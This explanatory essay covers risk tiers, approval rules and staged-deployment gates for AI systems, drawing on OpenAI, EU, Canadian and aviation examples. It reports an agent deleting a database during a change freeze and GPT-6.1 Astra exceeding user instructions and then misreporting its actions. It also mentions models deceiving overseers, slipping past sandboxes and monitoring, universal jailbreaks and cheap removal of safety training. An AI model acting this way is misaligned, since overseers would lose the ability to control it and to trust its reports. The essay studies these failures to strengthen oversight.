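- It is severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- It is "net new", so nobody could have caused the same harm in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- It is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once or that no feasible measure could remedy it.

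Three areas currently meet them: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

Because the last criterion contains an "or", a harm can meet it without being irreversible. A cyberattack that does immediate damage can qualify even if engineers could later repair all of it. A slow harm, however large, qualifies only if nobody could remedy it. OpenAI includes AI research partly on this ground, calling a runaway acceleration "potentially irremediable". Once a capability is on the tracked list, OpenAI sets its level by what the model can do and gives no separate weight to how long the damage would last.

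The second criterion is more worrying, because a risk can fail it just by being hard to measure. OpenAI keeps a separate group of research categories for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria. It plans responses to these dangers but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. One is a model's ability and tendency to undermine its safeguards, for example by deceiving its overseers. This danger may be the most relevant one for an organisation that runs something like the test writer.

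Each tracked area has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards. For a Critical model, it also wants safeguards during development. The 2025 text commits it to halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

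In September 2026 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is useful to know, and a list of uses would not have revealed it. But the rating stays the same when a customer has Astra summarise meetings. Acting on such a rating can also take a lot of compute. Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

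OpenAI has a second, lower threshold for severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. The dollar figure is at most a hundredth of the one in the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach. Even the lower threshold is far above the harms that most organisations need to sort. Robodebt, for example, would probably not have counted, because its harm was spread over many separate letters.

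The EU also has a tier for models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a measure that is crude but available before training starts. Developers can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply. Under the code, irreversibility can contribute to a risk being systemic, as can speed and a tendency to cascade, but it isn't required. Signatories must in any case assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Lasting harm therefore gets extra attention under the code, but neither the code nor OpenAI's framework has anything like a floor for harm that is both severe and irreversible.

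### Tiers of access

A model's rating can also determine who may have access to it. Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. "AI for Learning" consists of deliberately limited systems that anyone may download anonymously. "AI for Exploration" is for research and development, and requires registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" is only for vetted organisations, and its weights are never public.

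An assessor rates each system on four axes: capability *C*, autonomy *A*, the consequences of errors in its field *D*, and its declared use and demonstrated safety *S*. The system's overall tier is the highest tier it receives on any axis.

*T* = max{*T*(*C*), *T*(*A*), *T*(*D*), *T*(*S*)}

This is the worst-rating rule again, so a harmless declared purpose cannot lower the tier that a system's capability requires. Toh and Jain also sensibly give a system that hasn't yet been shown to be safe the narrowest access in its tier, or place it provisionally in the next tier up. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, gives an unknown answer the lowest score.

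Toh and Jain consider three candidates for assigning tiers. Developers can assign them quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Regulators have authority but are slow, and their thresholds are coarse. They prefer the third candidate, independent evaluators such as national AI safety institutes, with an international standards body publishing the criteria and the evidence each tier requires. This arrangement would remove the conflict of interest that makes risk hacking possible. It would also depend on evaluation methods that they admit are at an early stage, and on cooperation between countries. Developers in some of those countries will publish weights regardless.

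The proposal has no data behind it, and some of its rules seem too strict. For example, it puts any system offered for autonomous operation in the top tier. Read literally, that rule would require a simple program that books appointments by itself to go through the same vetting as a model that can attack power stations.

Toh and Jain's best argument is that a model rating describes only the version that was tested. Once the weights are public, other people can retrain the model, merge it with other models or connect it to new tools, and the test results may not hold for the modified version. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200. An organisation that downloads a modified model should therefore not assume that the original's tier still applies.

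### Actions: what an agent can't take back

An AI agent carries out a task in a series of steps, using tools such as email or a database. Toh and Jain's autonomy scale has five levels for such systems, from those that only answer prompts to those that can acquire resources or change their own deployment. Each agent gets a single level for everything it does, although its steps can differ a great deal.

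Suppose a benefits office has an agent process a change of address. The agent reads the claimant's letter, updates the file, emails a confirmation and pays the first month's rent to the new landlord. Reading the letter changes nothing, and a clerk can restore the old address for as long as the database keeps it. Nobody can unsend the email, but the bank may recover the payment if somebody notices the mistake soon enough. If the office requires approval for the whole task, a clerk spends most of the time checking steps that don't matter, but without any approval the rent may go to a stranger.

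The office can instead require approval only for steps that nobody can undo. It lists every tool the agent can use and records who could reverse each tool's effects, how, and until when. The agent can take any step that has a working remedy, and the step is logged. For any other step, the agent must wait while a person reviews the exact email or sum and decides. The software that runs the tools has to enforce this block, because an agent may ignore an instruction, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a database during a freeze on changes.

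Requiring approval only for irreversible actions saves a lot of work if those actions are rare, and they seem to be. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 steps a day would need about eight approvals. A clerk could spend five minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes, whereas approving all 1,000 steps at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours.

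The 0.8% figure is approximate because Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions with a limited view of each agent's surroundings and could not always tell whether a backup existed. Almost half of the activity was software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their work. An agent that writes to claimants all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. The figure also counts each action equally, whether it is an email to one colleague or the deletion of a company's records.

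Anthropic also found that experienced users of its coding agent let it run without approving each step in more than two-fifths of sessions, compared with roughly a fifth for new users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had moved from approving to supervising. Supervision works for errors that someone can still correct after noticing them, but interrupting the agent doesn't help once it has taken an irreversible step.

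Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives similar advice in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It advises organisations to consider, among other factors, how reversible an agent's actions are before choosing a task for it, and it recommends human approval at checkpoints such as permanent deletions and payments. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well so far. Keeping the number of approvals small is one of the few practical defences against this bias.

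Rating single actions also misses some risks. The same tool can write to one claimant or to 40,000. Steps that look harmless separately can do permanent damage together, as when an agent reads a medical letter and then pastes a sentence from it into a web search. The claims sorter is the hardest case for this approach because every one of its actions is reversible, so requiring approval for irreversible steps would never have stopped it. The evictions come from thousands of these actions that nobody reverses in time.

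### The records cleaner at three levels

Suppose the office runs the original records cleaner, with only 30 days of backups, as an agent on a model that its developer rates Critical for cyberattacks.

| What the assessor rates | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The use | Low | Finding duplicates is clerical work that lists of sensitive purposes tend to leave out |
| The model | Highest | It can find and exploit unknown security flaws |
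| The action of comparing two files | Low | It changes nothing |
| The action of marking a duplicate | Low | Staff can remove the mark |
| The action of deleting a file | High | After 30 days, the only copy of a medical letter may be gone |

The model has the most alarming rating, but that rating is unrelated to medical letters. If the office switched to a small model that couldn't attack anything, the model's rating would fall to the bottom of the scale, but the deletions might become more dangerous because a weaker model could make more false matches. The rating of the use is also a poor guide because it reflects the purpose somebody wrote on the form. Only the ratings of the actions reflect the worst realistic failure, and a floor for severe and irreversible harm would put the whole project in the top tier because of one step.

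The office still has to consider the model, because the list of actions is complete only if the agent can't do anything that isn't on it. OpenAI's framework warns that a model with strong cyber abilities that can also act for long periods without direction might get past the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it. An agent like that could, in principle, reach the backups. With a more capable model, the office should rely less on a list of permissions and more on physical separation, such as keeping backups on a machine that the agent has no connection to.

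## Wrong tiers and tiers that go out of date

A project's tier can be wrong from the start, either because the people who assigned it misjudged how the project could fail or because they stood to gain from a low tier. A correct tier can also become wrong when the project changes and nobody rates it again. The benefits office could make any of these mistakes with the claims sorter. An honest team might never think of evictions. A team with a launch date to meet might think of them and leave them off the form. A careful team might correctly rate a model that only sorts claims, and a year later a colleague might let the model put holds on payments without a new rating.

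### Misjudging the failure

Raters easily overlook harm that comes from waiting rather than from a decision. Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications by complexity. The model can find an applicant eligible, but it can't refuse anyone, and an officer makes every final decision. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's impact assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The department rated the system Level 2, "moderate impact". It chose "little to no impact" for people's rights and freedoms, partly because the model automates only favourable findings.

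The applicants wrote mostly about refusals and delays. One noted that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant, wanted her parents with her for the birth, and feared that a second refusal would hurt their later chances. An applicant the model sorts into a slower group may wait longer even though nobody has decided anything against them. The assessment gives little detail on how the sorting affects an application.

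None of this proves the rating was wrong. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts were specifically about visitor visas, and the applicants could not tell whether the model, a staff shortage or politics had held up their case. But a rater who considers only what a model can decide will miss the harm caused by waiting, which is most of the harm from the claims sorter.

Canada's questionnaire rarely prompts raters to think further. Das and colleagues found that only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises yes/no questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", which reasonable people could answer differently and which leave no room to explain.

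An outside review can have the same blind spot. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the visa model and, according to Das and colleagues, mainly evaluated the modelling. It praised the documentation and suggested trying more complex types of model, but the department declined because they would be harder to explain. This advice is useful, but experts in statistical models have no special knowledge of how a long delay affects a family.

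### Gaining from a low tier

Canadian departments complete their own assessments, and a lower level means less work for them. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) notes that the Canadian questionnaire scores answers in real time. Raters can learn from this which features make a system risky, but a less honest rater just above a cutoff can also see which answer to change. An outsider who reads the finished form usually can't tell a convenient answer from an honest mistake.

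Suppose a low tier saves a team an amount *c*, somebody discovers the under-rating with probability *q*, and the penalty is then *F*. A team that cared only about money would under-rate its project whenever

*c* > *q* × *F*

If the saving is £30,000 and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed £300,000 for honesty to be the cheaper choice. Most officials are more conscientious than this calculation assumes, but a scheme without checks or penalties depends entirely on their conscience. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff draft by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies on the Canadian rules, reported that the Treasury Board Secretariat had not yet disciplined anybody under them. The Secretariat's compliance framework allows financial penalties for individuals in severe cases.

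A tier that is too low also tends to go uncorrected. Canada requires expert review only from Level 2, so a department that wrongly puts a system at Level 1 avoids the experts who might have caught the mistake. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also suggests more frequent reassessment for Levels 3 and 4, so an under-rated system may be reassessed less often. Every scheme that assigns checks by tier has this weakness unless somebody also checks a sample of the low ratings.

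A project can also fall outside the scheme. Since 2018 the Canadian immigration department has used a tool called Chinook to condense visa files for its officers. Lawyers complained that some officers relied on the condensed version and refused people for generic reasons. The department maintains that Chinook is a Microsoft Excel-based tool, not AI, and that it makes no decisions itself. Even if both statements are true, they don't settle how much harm a bad summary can do. The directive covers any technology that assists an official's judgement, not only AI, but *Revisiting 'who gets in'* points out that the directive applies only to systems developed or procured after 1 April 2020. An older tool can therefore go without a rating however much officers rely on it.

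### Canada's missing numbers

Canadian departments have published few assessments. In the early days of the directive, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed a newspaper report that only one existed, submitted by the Treasury Board itself, and that the defence department had failed to complete one. Bitar and colleagues later counted five and attributed the low number to the pandemic, the directive's start date and possibly some departments not knowing about the rules. By August 2024 the number was 22, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

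The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced the government's first register of AI in the federal public service, published in November 2025. The register has 409 entries. The 22 assessments equal about 5% of that number, but this is not the share of systems that departments have assessed, because the two counts are 15 months apart and cover different things. The directive applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, whereas the register also includes translation tools, office chatbots and projects that departments are still exploring.

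*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 44% of the systems were in development and 39% in production, and that departments used 86% of them internally. Internal systems can still affect the public. One entry describes a tool that highlights "essential details" for officers who decide whether an employer may hire foreign workers. The directive has also covered internal services since 2023 (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Therefore, probably more than the 14% of entries that face outwards need an assessment, though the number could still be much smaller than 409.

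Readers could answer the question from the register if each entry linked to its assessment or explained why it didn't need one. The law professor Teresa Scassa suggests such links in *Canada's proposed AI Register* and says that the assessments are meant to be public "and some are".

Das, Tessono and colleagues focused more on what departments left out of their entries. About a quarter of the entries don't specify the data a system uses. Few explain how staff learn to interpret its output or recognise its failures. Some openly describe the system as a pilot. In others, departments promise accuracy and efficiency without mentioning that the system could be wrong, even for tasks such as checking identity documents, where errors are common. An outsider would need this missing information to challenge a tier. A reader could learn from a typical entry that a model sorts claims, but not whether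 officers ever overrule it.

The study is limited because it examines the descriptions, not the systems, and one researcher did the initial coding. The omissions may also come from haste rather than concealment because, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled this version of the register from existing material such as access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A second version is due by the end of 2026. According to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the register should eventually cover quality assurance, accountability and the handling of bias, and the new draft was on schedule in June.

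### The 737 MAX

A rating can also go out of date as a system grows, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled at steep angles. The first version acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two kinds of signal, the angle of the wing to the airflow and the force on the plane. It could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees.

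Aviation regulators sort failures by their effects, much as the military scale does. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the level for failures that add to the pilots' workload but don't usually endanger the plane. Regulators allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. They also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. The "major" rating therefore made it acceptable for MCAS to depend on a single angle sensor.

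That rating assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. The rating was therefore doubtful even for the small, early version.

In 2016, test flights revealed poor handling at low speeds as well. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the requirement for the second signal, and raised the limit for each activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now move the stabilizer about four times as far and activate in far more situations, but its hazard rating stayed the same.

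The US regulator, the FAA, later explained that the change had not triggered a new safety assessment because it didn't affect what was considered the most critical phase of flight, high-speed cruise. Moving the stabiliser does have less effect when a plane flies slowly, but this reasoning holds only if pilots face one activation at a time. Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its 2019 final report on the first crash that the simulator tests behind the rating had never let the stabiliser move the full 2.5 degrees. It also found that repeated activations would have added so much to the pilots' workload that Boeing should have reconsidered the rating.

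The US Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) also reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the larger authority, but key certification engineers did not.

Boeing had commercial reasons not to draw attention to MCAS. The House committee found that the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. In 2013 Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification and training work. This does not show that the engineers who chose "major" did so dishonestly, but it was not in the company's interest to ask whether the rating was still right.

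### What should reopen a tier

Any change in a system's powers, scale or users should reopen its tier, even one that seems minor. Boeing and the FAA had a reason for thinking that the larger authority didn't matter, and deciding whether a change matters takes the same judgement that may have been wrong in the original rating. A trigger should therefore be a fact that somebody can look up, such as a new permission. The new rating may well match the old one. Boeing might have chosen "major" again in 2016, but it would have had to defend the choice for a system that could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, and more people would have learned of the change.

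Canada's rule is similar. Departments must update a published assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes, and only a new assessment can change the level. Departments decide what counts as a change, so an organisation that copies the rule should add specific triggers.

| What changes | Trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Any new tool, permission or automatic step | The claims sorter can put a hold on a payment |
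| Scale | Volume has doubled since the last full rating | A second region sends its claims to the same model |
| Users | A new group operates the system or depends on it | Managers use the notes tool for disciplinary hearings |
| Safeguards | Somebody removes or weakens one | Officers stop rereading the fraud flags |
| Model | The supplier replaces the underlying model | The test writer runs on a new version |

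The comparison should always be with the version of the project that was last rated, not with last month's. If the number of claims grows by 10% a month, no single month's increase stands out, but the volume more than triples in a year. Small extensions of an agent's permissions can add up in the same way.

Re-rating projects after every trigger can take a lot of time. If an organisation has 300 projects, their suppliers update the models monthly and each re-rating takes two hours, the work comes to 7,200 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs. A ten-minute check of whether any recorded fact has changed would take 600 hours a year, and the organisation could then do the full re-rating only for projects where one has. A fixed review date is still necessary, because some changes happen outside the project. For example, the claims sorter becomes more dangerous if the government closes its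 emergency payment scheme, even if the software stays the same.

### Remedies and their costs

Outside reviewers have less to gain from a low tier than the project team does, and they may notice what the team takes for granted. They also cost money and need time to learn how a benefits office works. A reviewer whom the project team chooses and pays may be lenient in the hope of being hired again, so it helps if another part of the organisation appoints the reviewer. It also helps if at least one reviewer knows the people affected, such as a housing adviser for the claims sorter. Canada's central team offers departments help with assessments, but they don't have to accept it. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials responsible, told the World Privacy Forum that the quality of assessments had improved but was still uneven, and that those done with the team's help tended to be more robust.

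Publication lets outsiders do some of the checking for free. Since 2023, Canadian departments have had to publish their assessments and peer review findings before launch. Das, Ahmed and colleagues could compare the visa rating with applicants' accounts only because both documents were public. But the visa assessment also refers to bias tests and other material that the department has not published, so readers can't check much of the supporting evidence. Publishing everything would have drawbacks too, because details of a fraud check can help fraudsters, and staff who expect hostile readers may write less candidly.

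A second independent rating is most useful for borderline projects. Suppose each rater misses a serious failure in one project out of five. If the raters work independently and the organisation takes the higher of their tiers, it misses only one in 25. But if each rater also rates 10% of harmless projects too high, taking the higher tier raises that share to 19%. Asking a third person to settle disagreements would avoid some of these excessive ratings. Independence is hard to achieve, because two raters who read the same description will both miss anything the system can do that the team left out. The second rater should look up the system's permissions and talk to somebody who uses it.

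Penalties for under-rating are the hardest remedy to get right. If an organisation punishes every rating that turns out too low, sensible staff will rate everything high, and anyone who finds a mistake in their own form will have a reason to keep quiet. It is fairer to punish a team for hiding facts, such as leaving the payment hold out of its description, than for underestimating the effects of something it disclosed. An auditor can also prove that the team left the hold out.

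The organisation can also reduce what a team gains from a low tier by paying for reviews from a central budget. A low tier then no longer saves the team £30,000, but it still saves time, which may matter more to a team with a deadline.

### Tiers that are too high

A tier that is too high also does harm, partly because people find ways around it. Suppose the organisation puts the notes tool in its top tier and the review takes three months. Some employees will wait, and some will give up on a tool that would have saved them an hour a week. Others will paste their meeting transcripts into a chatbot on a personal account. The organisation then gets much the same summaries as the tool would have produced, but it has no control over who stores the transcripts and no record of how employees are using AI to make them.

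It is hard to know how often people avoid the process, because those who do don't report it. There is also little research on the people who take part. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues conducted 107 assessments with staff at a large online company. Their paper, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, identifies the experience of people who carry out assessments as a gap in earlier work.

The best protection is a lowest tier that is quick to get through. A team with a tool like the notes tool should be able to fill in a page and get an answer within a few days. Dangerous projects may use the quick route too, so somebody should check a random sample of low-tier projects. If ten of 200 belong higher, a check of 20 has about a two in three chance of finding at least one of them. That won't catch most of the errors, but it gives the organisation some idea of how common they are, and it means that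 projects with a low rating may still be checked. The sample should also include a few top-tier projects, because a team whose project was rated too high may have abandoned it without complaining.

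## Staged deployment: stages, gates and how much evidence is enough

Some faults appear only once people use a system, even if the team assigned its risk tier carefully. Staged deployment limits how many people those faults can hurt, because the team widens access only when evidence from the current stage supports it.

Suppose the benefits office tries the claims sorter in one district for three months, writes a report, and launches nationally on a date that a minister announced a year earlier. No decision depends on this pilot, because no result from the district could have stopped the launch. If the office only postpones the launch by three months, the delay gives it time to prepare but no evidence from real claims.

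Restricted access is a stage only if some result would lift the restriction. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* comes close to permanent restriction, since it gives chosen defenders, such as governments and healthcare providers, exclusive access to AI models for finding and fixing security flaws. According to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, the programme has more than 650 partners, who agree to limit access to their security staff. Google intends to expand partner access, but that intention alone does not make the restriction a stage.

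### What an organisation can widen

An organisation can expand a deployment by adding users, giving the system the power to do more, letting it do more before a person checks (increasing its autonomy), or using it for higher-stakes tasks. A plan for the claims sorter might do all four.

| Stage | What widens | What the claims sorter does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | Sorts copies of claims, and no officer sees the result |
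| 2 | Users | Shows its labels to officers in one district |
| 3 | Users | Shows its labels to officers everywhere |
| 4 | Powers | Puts a hold on a payment if an officer agrees |
| 5 | Autonomy | Releases small payments without a signature |
| 6 | Stakes | Sorts disability claims as well |

The office may decide to stop at stage 3 for good. If it continues, it should expand one thing at a time. If a launch adds nine districts and a new power together and complaints then double, nobody can tell which change caused the increase. Expanding this way slows the rollout, so a low-stakes project like the notes tool could reasonably skip most of the steps.

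### What a gate contains

To be of any use, a gate between two stages has to specify five things. For the step from one district to the whole country, the office might write this:

| Part of the gate | The office's choice |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of honest claimants the model sends to the fraud queue, counted separately for people who move often |
| Threshold | 95% confidence that the share is below 0.5% in every group |
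| Observation period | Six months of claims, plus 60 days to follow the last ones |
| Who decides | The head of claimant services, who does not run the project |
| Return to stage 1 | One eviction after a wrong flag, or three wrongly flagged frequent movers in a month |

The office should fix the threshold before it sees any results. A team that has spent a year on a model will find reasons to accept 0.8% if that is the result it gets. OpenAI had no such threshold for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update.

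The observation period must be longer than a failure takes to appear. If nobody loses a home in the first 60 days of waiting, a two-week trial will record no evictions, however bad the model is. AI companies tend to use short periods. The blogger miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that, under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. The evaluation group METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. Four weeks is long enough to run prepared tests but too short to observe harm that builds up over a season.

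Moving a system back to an earlier stage should require less evidence than moving it forward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule of this kind for models in training and testing. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is appropriate when stopping means losing a few hours' work. An organisation can move a system back only while it controls that system, so this option is gone once it has published a model's weights.

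### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and the uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and so

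*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a run of *n* cases without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. The rule does not give a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/*n*, because that probability also depends on how good the system seemed before the trial.

| Uses without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow among 200,000 claims a year |
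|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 2 |

A system that has handled 1,000 claims without a mistake could still make 600 serious mistakes a year, though a manager who hears of that record will probably think the system is safe. Showing that the rate of serious mistakes is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 claims without a serious mistake. That is a year and a half of the whole country's caseload, so no pilot in one district could supply them. Evidence about rare, severe failures usually has to come from outside the pilot. For example, the office might withhold the system's power to stop payments, which rules out one kind of failure without having to estimate its frequency.

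The arithmetic also shows that the model cannot pass the office's gate in the time allowed. If the district handles 10,000 claims in six months and 2% of them come from people who move often, the office will see only 200 such claims. Even if the model gets every one right, the bound for that group is 3/200, or 1.5%, three times the threshold. The office needs about 600 of these claims, so it should run the trial in three districts or for 18 months.

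A system that only just meets the standard will usually fail the test. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of 300,000 clean uses is only 5%. If the rate is a tenth of that, the chance is still only 74%. An organisation that does not want to reject good systems can allow some failures and test for longer. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so meeting the same standard takes about 474,000 uses.

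The team must not restart the count after every failure until it gets a clean run. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 runs. If the team can try 20 times, the chance of passing at least once is about 64%. Restarting is fair after a real repair, but someone should record the number of restarts. A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog sets a sensible limit on retries. If tests reveal signs of misalignment, the developers look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again, but they change plans if the attempts keep failing in the same way.

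The rule of three can also help to choose the size of the next stage. After *n* uses without a failure, a stage of *m* uses should produce at most about 3 × *m*/*n* failures, if conditions stay the same. A stage twice as large could therefore produce up to about six failures, and one ten times as large up to about 30. The claims sorter should grow in smaller steps than the notes tool, because 30 wrong dates in meeting summaries would be tolerable but 30 evictions would not.

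### What breaks the calculation

Uses are often not independent. If a model makes the same decision about similar claims, 1,000 similar claims are closer to one test than to 1,000. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of uses in each cluster, such as an office, and *r* is how strongly results within a cluster resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If 1,000 clean claims come from ten offices, with 100 from each, even an *r* of 0.1 reduces the effective number to about 92 and raises the bound from 0.3% to 3.3%.

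A clean record may also mean that nobody noticed the failures. If people notice a share *s* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*s* × *n*). The office can estimate *s* by planting errors. If it adds 50 wrongly flagged claims to the officers' work and they catch 20, *s* is about 40%, and 1,000 apparently clean claims show only that the failure rate is below 0.75%. For the test writer, *s* may be close to zero, because a model with a missed danger looks just like a safe one, so more uses would hardly help. The company has to plant dangerous traits in models and see whether the test writer finds them.

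Finally, the next stage may differ from the one before. In a pilot, officers know they are being watched and read each file carefully, but a year after the national launch many of them may sign without reading. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the clean record applies to a version that is no longer in use. A fault that ordinary users would meet once in a million uses can also occur a thousand times a day after a criminal finds it and shares the method.

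### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI's GPT-2 was an early model that wrote fairly convincing text. In February 2019 the company published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

OpenAI had not stated a gate in advance. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, without giving a threshold for further release. The stages did produce evidence. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version published in August, so releasing the full model added little danger on that measure. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But two recent graduates had already published their own model of the same size in August,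 so withholding the original was less useful by then. A company's gate controls only its own releases, and others may build the same capability before the observation period ends.

### GPT-5.6, June 2026

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. About 20 partners received the model on 26 June, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026).

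OpenAI's framework already had one threshold, the Critical level for cyberattacks, and the company judged that Sol, the strongest version, was below it. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. But the preview had no such threshold. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) promised wider access "in the coming weeks" and named no result that would postpone it.

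OpenAI said it hoped to learn whether the safeguards held back misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Trusted partners are well placed to answer the second question, since they will complain if a safeguard blocks a legitimate security check. They can reveal much less about misuse, because OpenAI chose them for being unlikely to attempt it. OpenAI relied more on deliberate attacks to test whether the safeguards prevented misuse. These included more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get past a model's safeguards in many different situations.

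GPT-5.6 became public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026) reports that it was the first leading US model to go through a government access process before release. According to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*, the Commerce Department, working with the White House, had to approve the release. So by then someone could have refused, but there was still no public measure or threshold for approval.

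### Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026

On 30 September 2026 Google announced its new model Gemini 4 Argon but withheld it from the public "for now", as Digital Journal put it in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A small group of cybersecurity partners got it first. Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (2026) reported that paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would follow, with no date for a general launch.

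Google came a little closer to stating a gate than OpenAI had with GPT-5.6. According to Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, Google would widen access once it was convinced that the model was robust enough. This condition names who decides, but an outsider could not have checked whether Argon met it, because Google could choose what "robust enough" meant when the time came.

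Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. This was again 13 days after the restricted stage began. Security partners could have found faults in that time and Google could have fixed them, but the model might also have come out on the same day whatever they found. Two models passing is weak evidence about whether the restricted stage was a real gate, since good models ought to pass one.

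### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

The clearest sign that a gate works is that it stops a model from being released. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI scrapped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers raised in internal tests. These were alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done.

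The second fault makes the first more serious. An agent that exceeds its instructions but reports this honestly gives its users a chance to repair the damage. Misreporting lowers the share of failures that people notice, so a later stage with real customers could have seemed to produce fewer failures than it did. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, which would have given people fewer chances to catch a false account.

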